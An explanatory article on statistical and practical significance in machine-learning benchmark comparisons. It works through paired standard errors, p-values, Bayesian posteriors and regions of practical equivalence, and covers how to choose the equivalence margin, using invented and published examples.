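# Practical and statistical significance in machine-learning benchmark comparisons: highest density intervals and regions of practical equivalence

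## What is being compared when one system scores higher than another?

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that people use to score computer systems. A system may be a classifier that sorts images into categories, a language model, or an agent, which is a language model together with its tools and prompts. A difference in scores is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance between two equally good systems. It is practically significant if it is large enough to matter for some stated use. With enough items, a difference can be statistically significant even if it is too small for anyone to act on.

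One method for assessing both practical and statistical significance came into machine learning from psychology. Before seeing any results, the analyst chooses the smallest difference between systems that would matter. Differences smaller than this in either direction form the region of practical equivalence. The analyst then estimates the true difference as a probability distribution and checks where its most credible values, the highest density interval, lie relative to that region.

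### The items are a sample

A score of 79% on a thousand arithmetic problems describes how a system did on those problems, but most people want to know how it would do on all problems of that kind, most of which nobody has written down. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" and the score as an estimate of the system's average over that population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the tested items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider population "generalized accuracy". Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

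The same distinction applies when two systems are compared. The score difference between systems A and B is A's score minus B's, in percentage points ("points" from here on). The observed difference is the one on the items at hand, and the true difference is the one over the whole population of items. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) also defines the target of the comparison as the true difference. If there is no population beyond the items at hand, the difference on them is a fixed quantity and needs no test, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) notes.

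Sometimes the fixed set of questions is itself the target. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions a driving test whose questions are public, and important open problems such as P versus NP. For most benchmarks, though, people care about the wider population of questions, and the random draw is an idealisation, because benchmark authors write or collect questions rather than picking them at random from a list of all possible ones. Every figure below relies on this idealisation. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn that assumptions of this sort are easy to write down but hard to satisfy or verify.

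Language models add a second source of chance, since the same model can answer the same item differently on another run. Wang calls this prediction noise, as distinct from data noise, which comes from the random selection of items. Averaging several answers per item reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

### Two invented comparisons

Suppose that A and B each answer every item once, on a small benchmark and, in a separate comparison, on a large one.

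| | Small benchmark | Large benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Both right | 700 | 14,800 |
| Only A right | 90 | 1,060 |
| Only B right | 50 | 940 |
| Neither right | 160 | 3,200 |
| Score of A | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Score of B | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| Observed difference | 4.0 points | 0.6 points |

A leaderboard would normally show only the two scores. The four counts above them also show how the systems compare item by item. On the small benchmark, the two systems had the same result on 860 items. A's whole lead comes from the other 140, where A did better on 90 and B did better on 50.

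Comparing the systems pair by pair in this way removes a good deal of noise. Wang illustrates this with exams. If A scored 50% on this year's exam and B scored 60% on last year's, B may have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the ten-point difference, so it is stronger evidence that B is better. In Williams's algebra, both systems' results on an item include the same difficulty term, which cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Pairing removes the most noise when the systems do poorly on the same items, as language models of similar ability tend to do.

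Kotawala compared how many items the paired and unpaired calculations required in 40 comparisons among five open-weight language models. The paired calculation required fewer every time, by a median factor of 2.15 and a maximum of 5.39. Miller also recommends pairing and regards the reduction in noise as requiring nothing extra, but pairing is possible only if someone has kept the item-level results, which published tables of scores often omit.

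### The standard error of the difference

The standard error measures how much the observed difference would typically vary between random draws of items. For paired right-or-wrong results, calculating it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

Give each item the value +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they agree. The average of these values is the observed difference, *d*. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Squaring turns both +1 and −1 into 1 and leaves 0 alone, so the average of the squares is just the share of items on which the systems disagree, *s*. The variance is therefore *s* − *d*², the expression that Wang derives in an appendix. Averaging over *N* independent items divides the variance by *N*, and the square root returns the result to the scale of the scores:

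$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{s-d^2}{N}}$$

On the small benchmark *s* is 140/1,000, or 0.14, and *d* is 0.04:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14-0.0016}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0118$$

That is about 1.18 points. On the large benchmark *s* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.006:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10-0.000036}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

That is about 0.22 points. In either case, the squared difference has little effect, and the result depends almost entirely on how often the systems disagree and how many items there are. Because each system answered once per item, the formula covers prediction noise and data noise together.

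An analyst with only the scores would have to add the two systems' variances as if the systems had answered different items. The standard errors would then be 1.88 and 0.41 points, which would change the conclusion on the large benchmark.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Reading-comprehension benchmarks often ask many questions about the same passage, and a system that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On one such benchmark, DROP, Miller found that accounting for this grouping about tripled the standard error of a single model's score, from 0.44 points to 1.34. The invented items are not grouped in this way.

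### The p-value and the confidence interval

Suppose A and B are truly equal. Each item on which they disagree is then equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that 140 tosses split at least as unevenly as 90 to 50, in either direction, is about 1 in 1,000. For 2,000 tosses and a split of 1,060 to 940, it is about 8 in 1,000.

The p-values are 0.001 and 0.008. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the true difference is zero and that the rest of the statistical model is correct. Greenland and colleagues emphasize the second assumption. A small p-value may mean that the systems differ, or that some other assumption has failed, for example because somebody chose to report this comparison after seeing its low p-value.

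By a common convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Both invented results qualify, though the threshold is arbitrary. Kotawala reports a gap of 0.46 points between two language models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a benchmark where models choose the sensible continuation of a text. One standard version of the significance test gives a p-value of 0.049 and another gives 0.054, so whether the gap counts as significant depends on which version the analyst runs.

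Both versions are forms of McNemar's test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results, and both use only the disagreements. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which applies the test to a grammar benchmark, explains that items on which the two sides agree carry no information about a difference. That is correct when testing whether a difference exists, but the number of agreements does affect how big the difference is. If the same 90 and 50 disagreements had occurred among 10,000 items instead of 1,000, the p-value would be the same, but A's lead would be 0.4 percentage points instead of 4.

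Unlike a p-value, a confidence interval shows how large the difference might be. To find the 95% interval, the analyst repeats the test for other supposed values of the true difference (one point, two points and so on) and keeps every value that the test does not reject at the 0.05 level. With this many items, the interval is well approximated by the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 1.7 to 6.3 points on the small benchmark and 0.16 to 1.04 points on the large one. Both intervals exclude zero, which agrees with the two low p-values.

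With the unpaired standard error, the interval for the large benchmark would run from −0.2 to 1.4 points. Because this interval includes zero, the difference would no longer be statistically significant, even though the systems' answers are unchanged.

The 95% means that if many analysts drew fresh items and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true difference. It is not the probability that the true difference lies between 1.7 and 6.3. The percentage can also be lower when there are few items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of a single model's score on 100 items in which nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The procedure is much more reliable with a thousand items.

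People often get these definitions wrong, including people who teach them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians. Every group included people who mistook a p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true, or a confidence interval for a range that probably contains the true value.

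### The prior and the posterior distribution

The mistake is understandable, since what most people want to know is how probable it is that A is better, and by how much. Bayesian statistics gives an answer of that form, at the price of an extra ingredient. The analyst has to begin with a prior distribution, which states how plausible each possible true difference is before the data come in. The data then turn it into a posterior distribution:

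$$\text{posterior} = \text{prior} \times \frac{\text{probability of the data if this difference were the true one}}{\text{average probability of the data over all differences}}$$

According to *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, values that predicted the data relatively well become more plausible, and the others become less so. *Navigating the Bayes maze*, a tutorial for psychologists, describes this step as reallocating credibility among the possible values.

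For paired right-or-wrong results, Williams describes a common prior that treats every combination of the four shares (both right, only A right, only B right, neither right) as equally plausible. The posterior is then a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are simply the four counts with one added to each. For the small benchmark, the estimated true difference is about 4.0 points, with a standard deviation of 1.18 points, and the probability that A is truly ahead is 99.96%. For the large benchmark, the estimated difference is 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, and the probability is 99.6%.

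These are probabilities about the systems, unlike p-values. *Bayesian comparison of learning algorithms for dummies*, the guide to the baycomp software library, points out that a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 95% chance that A is better.

Here the middle 95% of each posterior nearly coincides with the confidence interval, so a reader who misread the interval as a probability statement would not be far wrong. This agreement depends on the prior. Suppose a sceptic believes that such systems seldom differ by much, and expresses this as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The sceptic's estimate for the small benchmark drops from 4.0 points to about 3.0. The estimate for the large benchmark stays at about 0.6, because 20,000 items outweigh almost any reasonable prior. Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors for benchmark scores, so that the results and not the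 analyst's expectations determine the error bars. They concede that an informative prior can give narrower error bars, but the information to justify it is usually missing.

### Is there a difference, and is it large enough to matter?

A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference between the systems, and the posterior probability that A is ahead measures how likely a difference in A's favour is. Neither depends on how the systems will be used. baycomp's guide compares a classifier with an accuracy of 85.14% to one with 85.13%. The first is surely better, and with enough data the difference will become statistically significant, but it is negligible in practice. Wang similarly points out that with enough repeated answers per item, any consistent advantage becomes significant, however small, so the analyst needs a separate standard for the size of the effect.

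The large benchmark provides good evidence that A is better than B. Whether A is better by enough depends on the smallest gain that would justify changing systems, which more test items cannot determine. For someone who would change only for a gain of at least one point, nearly all of the interval from 0.16 to 1.04 is too low. The small benchmark's estimate of the difference is five times less precise, but its whole interval lies above one point.

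## Why can a detectable difference be too small to matter?

A difference counts as statistically significant when it is large compared to its standard error. Statisticians call the ratio of the two *z*. For paired right-or-wrong results, it is

$$z=\frac{d}{\text{standard error}}=d\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-d^2}}$$

where *d* is the observed difference, *s* the share of items on which the systems disagree, and *N* the number of items. A p-value below 0.05 corresponds to a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction. As a benchmark grows, *d* and *s* settle near their true values, but *N* keeps rising. So unless the true difference is exactly zero, *z* will eventually pass 1.96.

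Suppose that two systems disagree on 10% of items and that one leads by 0.5 points. If the lead stays at 0.5 points while the benchmark grows, the results look like this:

| Items | Standard error | *z* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 points | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 points | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 16,000 | 0.25 points | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| 64,000 | 0.125 points | 4.0 | 0.00006 |

Each row has four times as many items as the one above, which halves the standard error. The 0.5-point lead becomes significant at about 15,400 items. A lead of 0.05 points would need about 1.5 million. These figures assume the observed difference equals the true one. In practice, the observed difference varies from sample to sample, and with 15,400 items it would fall short of the threshold about half the time. Miller's sample-size formula gives about 31,400 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true 0.5-point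 difference.

Small differences are easier to detect between systems that rarely disagree. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that a model and its compressed version disagree on 14.0% of items on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and 4.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At those rates, a 0.5-point difference would become statistically significant at about 21,500 and 7,400 items, respectively.

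A tiny p-value can also come from a small number of observations. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) compares several small language model designs, each trained ten times. Validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on, varied so little from run to run that every pair of the four main designs differed with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, the same designs were less than a point apart, and most of those differences were not significant.

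### Why p-values do not rank differences by importance

In the two invented comparisons, A's 0.6-point lead on the large benchmark has a *z* of about 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.007. Its 4-point lead on the small benchmark has a *z* of about 3.4 and a p-value of about 0.0007. The exact coin-toss calculation gave slightly higher p-values. The bigger lead has the smaller p-value here only because of the number of items in each benchmark. If the large benchmark had 40,000 items and the same percentages, *z* would be 3.8 and the p-value about 0.00015, so ranking the two results by p-value would put the 0.6-point lead first.

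The American Statistical Association warns in *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2016) that a smaller p-value does not necessarily mean a larger or more important effect. *REACT to NHST* (Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of aspirin for preventing heart attacks that stopped early because its p-value was below 0.00001. Many people were advised to take the drug, but the effect later turned out to be too small to matter in practice, and the advice had to change.

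Comparing average scores without a statistical test does not solve this problem, because it amounts to assuming that every difference is both real and large enough to be useful. *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (Gardner and Brooks, 2018) surveyed 87 studies that built models of how students do in online courses, and 51 of them compared average scores without a test.

### Is a difference of exactly zero ever plausible?

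In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) make a more basic objection to testing against zero. They argue that no two different classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, so the null hypothesis of zero true difference is false before anyone collects data, and rejecting it only confirms what everybody knew. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had made the same complaint about research in general. In a passage that Izbicki and colleagues quote, he calls the null hypothesis "always false in the real world" and asks why rejecting it should be a big deal.

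For most pairs of systems A and B, the true difference in accuracy is almost certainly not zero. It would be zero only if the items that only A gets right were exactly as common in the population as the items that only B gets right, and there is no reason to expect training two different systems to produce that balance.

Sometimes two systems do have the same true accuracy. Two models that guess at random on four-option questions both have a true accuracy of 25%, and two systems that can solve every item of an easy kind both have 100%. If a company moves a language model to new servers without meaning to change its answers, its engineers should test the hypothesis that the difference is zero, since the scores will vary a little between runs anyway. In Benavoli and colleagues' data, the p-value is 1.000 to three decimals on two of the 54 datasets, so the average difference on those two was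 about zero.

A test can be useful even when its null hypothesis is known to be false. Everyone may know in advance that A and B differ without knowing which is better, and a significant result indicates that the data are probably sufficient to tell. "Enough data" can also mean a very large number of items. If A and B disagree on 10% of items, a true difference of 0.01 points would take about 38 million items to become significant. On a benchmark with a few thousand items, a difference that small can be treated as zero.

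The argument is too strong as a general claim about classifiers, but it does undermine the common inference that a detected difference is worth acting on. If nearly every pair of systems differs by some amount, showing that a particular pair differs is very weak evidence that the difference matters.

### One pair of classifiers on five datasets

Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing naive Bayes, a simple classifier, with a refinement of it called AODE. They used cross-validation, splitting each dataset into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and rotating until every part had served as the test set. They did this ten times with new splits, which gave 100 differences in accuracy per dataset.

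On the hepatitis dataset, 15 of these differences gave a p-value of 0.077, and all 100 gave 0.048. An analyst would have reported a significant difference between the classifiers only with the full set. Yet in both cases the whole distribution of differences lay within one point of zero.

This example is less clean than the benchmark arithmetic above because the training sets in cross-validation overlap, so the 100 results are not independent. The test that Benavoli and colleagues use corrects for this, and as a result the standard error cannot fall below a third of the standard deviation of the results, however often the analyst repeats the procedure. Going from 15 results to 100 lowers it by only about 17% if the spread stays the same. Detecting smaller differences takes a larger dataset or more datasets. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani,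 Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) notes that the signed-rank test, which researchers usually recommend for comparisons across many datasets, easily gives a significant result for a small difference if the collection is large.

On the datasets ecoli and iris, both p-values are about 0.001 or lower. The individual differences on ecoli run from 10 points in favour of naive Bayes to 25 points in favour of AODE, while those on iris run from zero to 7 points in favour of AODE. The p-values alone don't show that the differences are five times as spread out on ecoli. The practical conclusion happens to be the same for both datasets. Benavoli and colleagues judge AODE to be better by more than a point on each, since the average difference is much less uncertain than the individual ones.

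High p-values can be just as uninformative. The p-values for audiology (0.622) and breast-cancer (0.598) are similar, but nearly all of the differences on audiology lie within one point of zero, while those on breast-cancer are more spread out. The two classifiers therefore look equivalent only on audiology. But when Benavoli and colleagues computed the posterior distribution of the average difference, they could not say for either dataset whether the classifiers were practically equivalent.

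### "Not significant" does not mean "the same"

A high p-value can mean that the systems perform similarly, or that there is too little data to separate them. Benavoli and colleagues ran 540 comparisons among five classifiers. The test found no significant difference in 341 of them, but they could declare the classifiers practically equivalent in only 74 of those 341.

Small benchmarks produce many such results. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has 322 items in its main test set, and its top five fine-tuned systems disagree with each other on an average of 3.6% of them, or about 12 items. For an 80% chance of significance at the stricter threshold of 0.01, the true difference would have to be about 3.6 points, so one system would have to be right, and the other wrong, on essentially all 12. The largest difference among the five is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items.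 Two systems that disagree on a quarter of those would need to be 34 points apart, which is impossible because a difference in scores can't exceed the share of items on which the systems disagree. *PolyRoute* sensibly does not rank systems by language.

Larger benchmarks also fail to separate some models that are adjacent in a ranking. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine language models and found that 3 of the 8 differences between adjacent models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This does not show that those three pairs are tied. A formal claim of equivalence would require declaring a range of negligible differences, such as one point either way, and testing whether the true differences fall inside it. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* makes no such claim about its BLiMP results for this reason.

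According to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, whom Izbicki and colleagues quote, a non-significant result supports the null hypothesis if the test had a high probability, say 95%, of detecting an appreciable error in that hypothesis. Somebody still has to decide how large an error is "appreciable", because the p-value doesn't determine this.

### Do small gains survive outside the test?

The uncertainty discussed so far comes only from sampling a limited number of items from the right population. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argues that the population is often the wrong one. Simple classifiers achieve most of the attainable accuracy. On ten datasets, linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, achieved about 85% or more of the best published method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. More sophisticated methods gain their extra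 accuracy from finer details of the data, which are less likely to persist when conditions change.

Hand's main example is a set of personal loans from a UK bank. Hand used every other customer among the first 5,000 to build a linear classifier and a more complicated decision tree that predicted who would default, then tracked how both performed up to the 60,000th customer. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would not have known how the first 5,000 turned out, and could not have started using the tree, until about the time that customer applied.

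Changing customers are one of several sources of error. A diagnostic rule developed at one hospital may be used on different patients at another. Some of the labels may be wrong. A bank that defines default as three months of missed payments may later prefer four. Adding test items from the old population doesn't reduce these errors, and the standard error doesn't include them. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, adds that no degree of statistical significance can make up for measuring an improvement on the wrong population.

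This doesn't follow for every kind of change. If new conditions lower both systems' scores by five points, the difference between them stays the same. Hand's argument depends on changes that hurt the better system more. The loan data are good evidence that this can happen, but they are only one dataset from one industry.

Four replies appeared with Hand's paper. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, supports it from experience in credit scoring. The oldest data behind a model are commonly three years old when a lender starts using it, and the lender may then use it for another three. Lenders would profit greatly from better predictions, yet many still use simple regression models. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, agrees in general but points out that some unknowns are manageable, in which case a small difference can be meaningful. For example, an analyst who doesn't know how costly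 each type of error will be, or how common each class, can plot both classifiers' expected costs for every combination and see where each has the lower cost.

Friedman (2006), in another *Comment*, doubts that older methods cope better with change, since analysts can also restrict how closely newer ones fit the training data. He also objects to dismissing small differences in error rates. If a zip-code reader makes twice as many errors, even if errors are rare, misdirected mail costs the post office twice as much. On one of Hand's ten datasets, the linear method's error rate was 8.3% and the best method's was 1.4%. Stine (2006), also in a *Comment*, says this reduction might be worth a lot of money, but nobody can judge without knowing the application. Hand concedes that small gains can be valuable, such as in medical screening, provided the people screened resemble those in the data.

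Friedman's point applies to the large benchmark, where A's 0.6-point lead cuts errors by about 3%, from 21.3% to 20.7%. If the scores were 99.3% and 98.7%, the same lead would cut errors by nearly half. Corani and colleagues cite Hand when they propose treating differences of less than one point as negligible in practice. Hand's paper contains no such threshold, and a post office that applied it would treat a new zip-code reader as no better than its current one even if the new one made about half as many errors.

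## How is the margin of practical difference chosen?

The margin is the smallest difference that would matter for a stated use. With a margin of 1 point, the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE, runs from −1 to +1.

In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, the psychologist Lakens traces the idea to the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, who suggested in 1954 testing whether two averages differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest", rather than whether they differ at all. Drug researchers developed formal equivalence tests from the 1970s on. The psychologist John Kruschke later combined the region with Bayesian estimation, and Corani and colleagues took it from his work to compare classifiers. Other names for the region or its limits include indifference zone, equivalence margin and smallest effect size of interest.

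### One limit or two

A symmetric region suits a comparison where a difference in either direction matters, but many decisions need only one limit. A company that already uses B wants to know whether A is better by at least the margin. If not, it keeps B, whether A is about as good or much worse. Lakens calls this kind of test a minimum-effect test.

A company that hopes to replace B with a cheaper A can ask an easier question, whether A is worse than B by less than the margin. Medical researchers call this non-inferiority. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) apply it to typed decision models, which choose from a list of options that a program supplies and give each option a probability. One of their models, Jev, is available only through its vendor's interface, while anyone can download the other, Laya, and train it further. A user might reasonably settle for Laya once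 it trails Jev by less than their margin of 2 points.

### Working out the margin from costs

The best-founded margins come from the consequences of the decision. Suppose a company runs B on a million tasks a year. Moving to A would cost $60,000, and each additional success is worth $5. The lead at which A pays for itself within a year is

$$\frac{\text{cost of switching}}{\text{tasks}\times\text{value of a success}}=\frac{60{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000\times 5}=0.012$$

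or 1.2 points. On the large invented benchmark, the 95% interval for A's lead ran from 0.16 to 1.04 points. All of it is below 1.2, so if the company's tasks resemble the benchmark's, it should keep B.

The answer depends on how long the company expects to use A. Over three years, the break-even lead drops to 0.4 points. That is inside the interval, so the same data no longer show whether A's lead is large enough to break even.

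Running costs also change the margin. If A costs one cent more per task, the first-year cost rises by $10,000 and the break-even lead rises to 1.4 points. If A costs ten cents less per task, it saves $100,000 a year. These savings justify a non-inferiority margin of 0.8 points, meaning the company should switch even if A is worse by up to that much.

By the same sums, a symmetric region makes sense when the two systems have equal running costs. A company that owns B then needs a 1.2-point lead to move to A, and a company that owns A needs the same lead to move to B. Between −1.2 and +1.2, each should keep what it has. If A costs one cent more per task, the region runs from −1.0 to +1.4, because the extra cost makes moving to A harder to justify and moving to B easier. A buyer who owns neither system and faces equal prices has no switching cost, so the margin is zero and the sensible choice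 is the system with the higher expected score, however small the lead.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, does a similar calculation with real agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Huang subtracts a penalty from each agent's success rate for every dollar an attempt costs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first of four agents until the penalty reaches 5.14 percentage points per dollar, when o4-mini overtakes it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore a better buy than o4-mini only if a success is worth more than about $19.50. These figures come from the observed scores alone, and Huang found too little data to separate any two of the four agents by success rate.

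When a benefit has no obvious monetary value, the margin can be based on people's reactions. Lakens describes a study testing the theory that women's faces redden during the fertile part of their cycle as a signal to men. Redness did increase, but too little for men to see, so the result counted against the theory. In a depression study, researchers compared changes in patients' questionnaire scores with the patients' own reports of whether they felt better. The smallest change that mattered to patients was a 17.5% reduction from their starting score. The maker of a writing assistant could similarly ask users whether a new version seems better, and set the margin at the smallest benchmark gain for which they say it does.

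### Points of accuracy or share of errors?

A margin in points treats a gain from 76% to 78% like a gain from 96% to 98%. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, objects that most people in machine learning would find the second gain more impressive. It removes half of the remaining errors, while the first removes 8% of them. The alternative is to set the margin as a share of errors removed, and the two kinds of margin diverge quickly as scores rise:

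| Current accuracy | Errors removed by a 2-point gain | Gain that removes 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 4.0 points |
| 76% | 8% | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 20% | 1.0 point |
| 96% | 50% | 0.4 points |
| 99% | impossible | 0.1 points |

The right kind of margin depends on what an error costs. Each of Wainer's gains would give the company with a million tasks a year 20,000 more successes. If every failure costs the same, both gains are worth $100,000, even though one looks more impressive, so the margin should be set in points.

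The share of errors matters more when tasks depend on each other. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently. Raising the success rate per step from 96% to 98% raises the success rate for the whole job from 66% to 82%, but raising it from 76% to 78% raises the whole job's rate only from 6% to 8%. An analyst could also keep a margin in points and apply it to whole jobs, which is simpler if the benchmark measures them.

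A margin in points can be unusable near the top of the scale. If B scores 99.2%, no system can beat it by a full point, so a one-point margin rules out a practical improvement whatever the test results. That may be correct for a company that loses $5 per failure, but it would make little sense for software that controls something dangerous.

Relative margins need some care because the size of a relative difference depends on which model is the baseline. Going from a 10% error rate to 8% is a 20% decrease, but going from 8% to 10% is a 25% increase. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this in its guidance on comparing versions of a drug by allowing a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. These limits are reciprocals, so the result is the same whichever drug is the baseline.

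### One point by convention

People who publish benchmark comparisons seldom know their readers' costs, which also differ from reader to reader. Most published margins are therefore substitutes for a cost calculation. The most common margin for classifiers is one percentage point of accuracy. Corani and colleagues call it "a sensible default" and add that no limits are uniquely correct. They rely on Hand's argument, which does not include a specific figure.

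Wainer complains that Benavoli and colleagues, who use the same margin, give no justification for it. But he notes that it is close to a threshold he proposed in 2016 and twice the one he and Cawley proposed in 2021, each based on different empirical evidence. So one point is at least a plausible size for typical classifier comparisons. It was also in use before any new study began, so nobody can accuse an analyst of picking it to suit the results, as they could with a tailor-made margin.

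The convention of using 0.01 for accuracy does not carry over to other measures, even ones that also run from 0 to 1, such as AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A gain of 0.01 therefore means that one more such pair in a hundred is in the right order, not that one more decision in a hundred is correct. As of 2022, Wainer knew of no margin proposed for AUC.

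### A fraction of the standard deviation

Psychologists often measure things on scales with no natural unit, so they divide a difference by the standard deviation of the scores to get Cohen's *d*. Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 a small effect, based on the effects that social scientists typically find. Kruschke proposed half of that for the limits of the region, plus or minus 0.1 standard deviations. He stressed that this is a fallback for when nobody can connect the effect to real consequences.

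The first problem on a benchmark is deciding which standard deviation to use. On the large invented benchmark, the item-by-item differences have a standard deviation of about 0.32, which gives a margin of 3.2 points. A single system's right-or-wrong results at 79% accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.41, which gives a margin of 4.1 points. Both margins are several times the one-point convention.

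If two systems give different results on fewer than about 1% of items, the item-by-item version of the margin is larger than any lead one could have over the other, so they would count as equivalent even if one did better on every item where they differed.

Lakens recommends setting margins in raw units for another reason. To turn a standardised margin into points, the analyst has to use the sample's standard deviation, so the margin varies from sample to sample. He regards the resulting bias as minor in any one test, and accepts that a standardised margin helps people who don't yet know how much their measure varies.

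Peña and Herbold (2025), in *SELU*, show how easily this can go wrong. They compare language models on software-engineering text tasks, and they give the region for each pair of models as ±0.1 times the pair's Cohen's *d*. The convention is 0.1 times the standard deviation. Cohen's *d* contains the observed difference, so under the formula as printed, the margin grows with the very result it is supposed to judge:

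| Compared with GPT-2 XL | Observed difference | Cohen's *d* | Margin as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 points | 0.061 | 0.6 points |
| GPT-4o with three examples | 15.4 points | 0.831 | 8.3 points |
| FastText, an older method | 18.1 points | 1.154 | 11.5 points |

Two models with identical averages would have a margin of zero. With σ for the standard deviation of the scores across tasks, the ratio of difference to margin is

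$$\frac{\text{difference}}{0.1\times\text{difference}/\sigma}=10\,\sigma$$

and the difference has cancelled out. Every model in the study has a σ of at least 0.128, so the observed difference would exceed the margin by a factor of about 1.3 or more for every pair, however close the two models were. Hardly any pair could ever qualify as equivalent.

The formula may just be a mistake in the write-up. The software package Autorank did the calculations, and Peña and Herbold remark that high variance across tasks puts much of the posterior inside the region. That fits the usual convention, under which more variance widens the region rather than narrowing it as the printed formula would. With the usual convention, the margin between GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B would be about 1.3 points.

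### The chance of winning on a new dataset

Wainer defines the margin as a range of probabilities, so it has no units. His model estimates the probability that one algorithm will beat another on a new dataset, and he treats the two as equivalent if that probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. At the upper limit, one algorithm would win on 11 of 20 datasets. Wainer describes the limits as "somewhat arbitrary" and invites other researchers to change them.

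This approach is attractive because the same region works for any measure of performance. An analyst can't sensibly add an average error of $30,000 in predicting house prices to an average error of 3.3 in predicting wine quality, but can still count the datasets on which each algorithm did better.

The drawback is that the region is based on how often an algorithm wins, regardless of the size of its wins. An algorithm that won by a hundredth of a point on every dataset would have a probability of winning close to 1, far outside the region, even though using it would bring no practical benefit. Wainer's partial remedy is to count very small wins as ties. On one dataset, two versions of gradient-boosted trees scored 52.5% and 52.4%, while each version's score varied by two or three points between parts of the data. Wainer argues that a 0.1-point gap should not count as a win when scores vary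 that much.

### What the benchmark can resolve

This remedy bases the threshold on measurement noise, as Brom and Weigang do with their 2-point margin. They tested on 2,000 items, where an accuracy near 95% is uncertain by about one point in either direction. They conclude that 2 points is the smallest margin a paired comparison could show, and they say they did not base it on the consequences of errors. A user for whom wrong actions have serious consequences should choose a smaller margin, which their scripts allow.

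A 2-point margin is cautious even if it is meant to reflect the smallest difference the benchmark can detect. If two systems both score 95% and disagree on 4% of the 2,000 items, the 95% interval for their difference extends about 0.9 points either way, so a margin well under 2 points would be testable.

A margin of this kind stops people from promising more precision than the benchmark can deliver, but it depends on the benchmark's size rather than on how large a difference matters in use. With 200,000 items, the same reasoning would give a margin ten times smaller, though nothing about the systems or their users would have changed. Kruschke makes this objection to a related proposal in psychology, which derives the margin from the number of participants a researcher can afford. He points out that a falling object does not land more softly when someone measures it with a worse instrument.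 If the benchmark is too small to test the margin that matters, researchers should report the comparison as undecided.

Huang also uses 2 points, but only as a default reporting rule for leaderboards that have no cost or switching rule of their own. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, 2 points equals ten tasks. The scores of the two submissions in Huang's worked example differed by two tasks.

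### Why the margin has to come before the data

An analyst who already knows the interval can get almost any verdict by adjusting the margin. In the large invented benchmark, the interval runs from 0.16 to 1.04 points. With a margin of 0.1, the whole interval is above the margin, so A is practically better. With a margin of 1.1, the whole interval is inside the region, so the systems are practically equivalent. With a margin of 0.5, the interval crosses the limit, so the comparison is undecided. A determined author could find a plausible-sounding argument for each of these margins.

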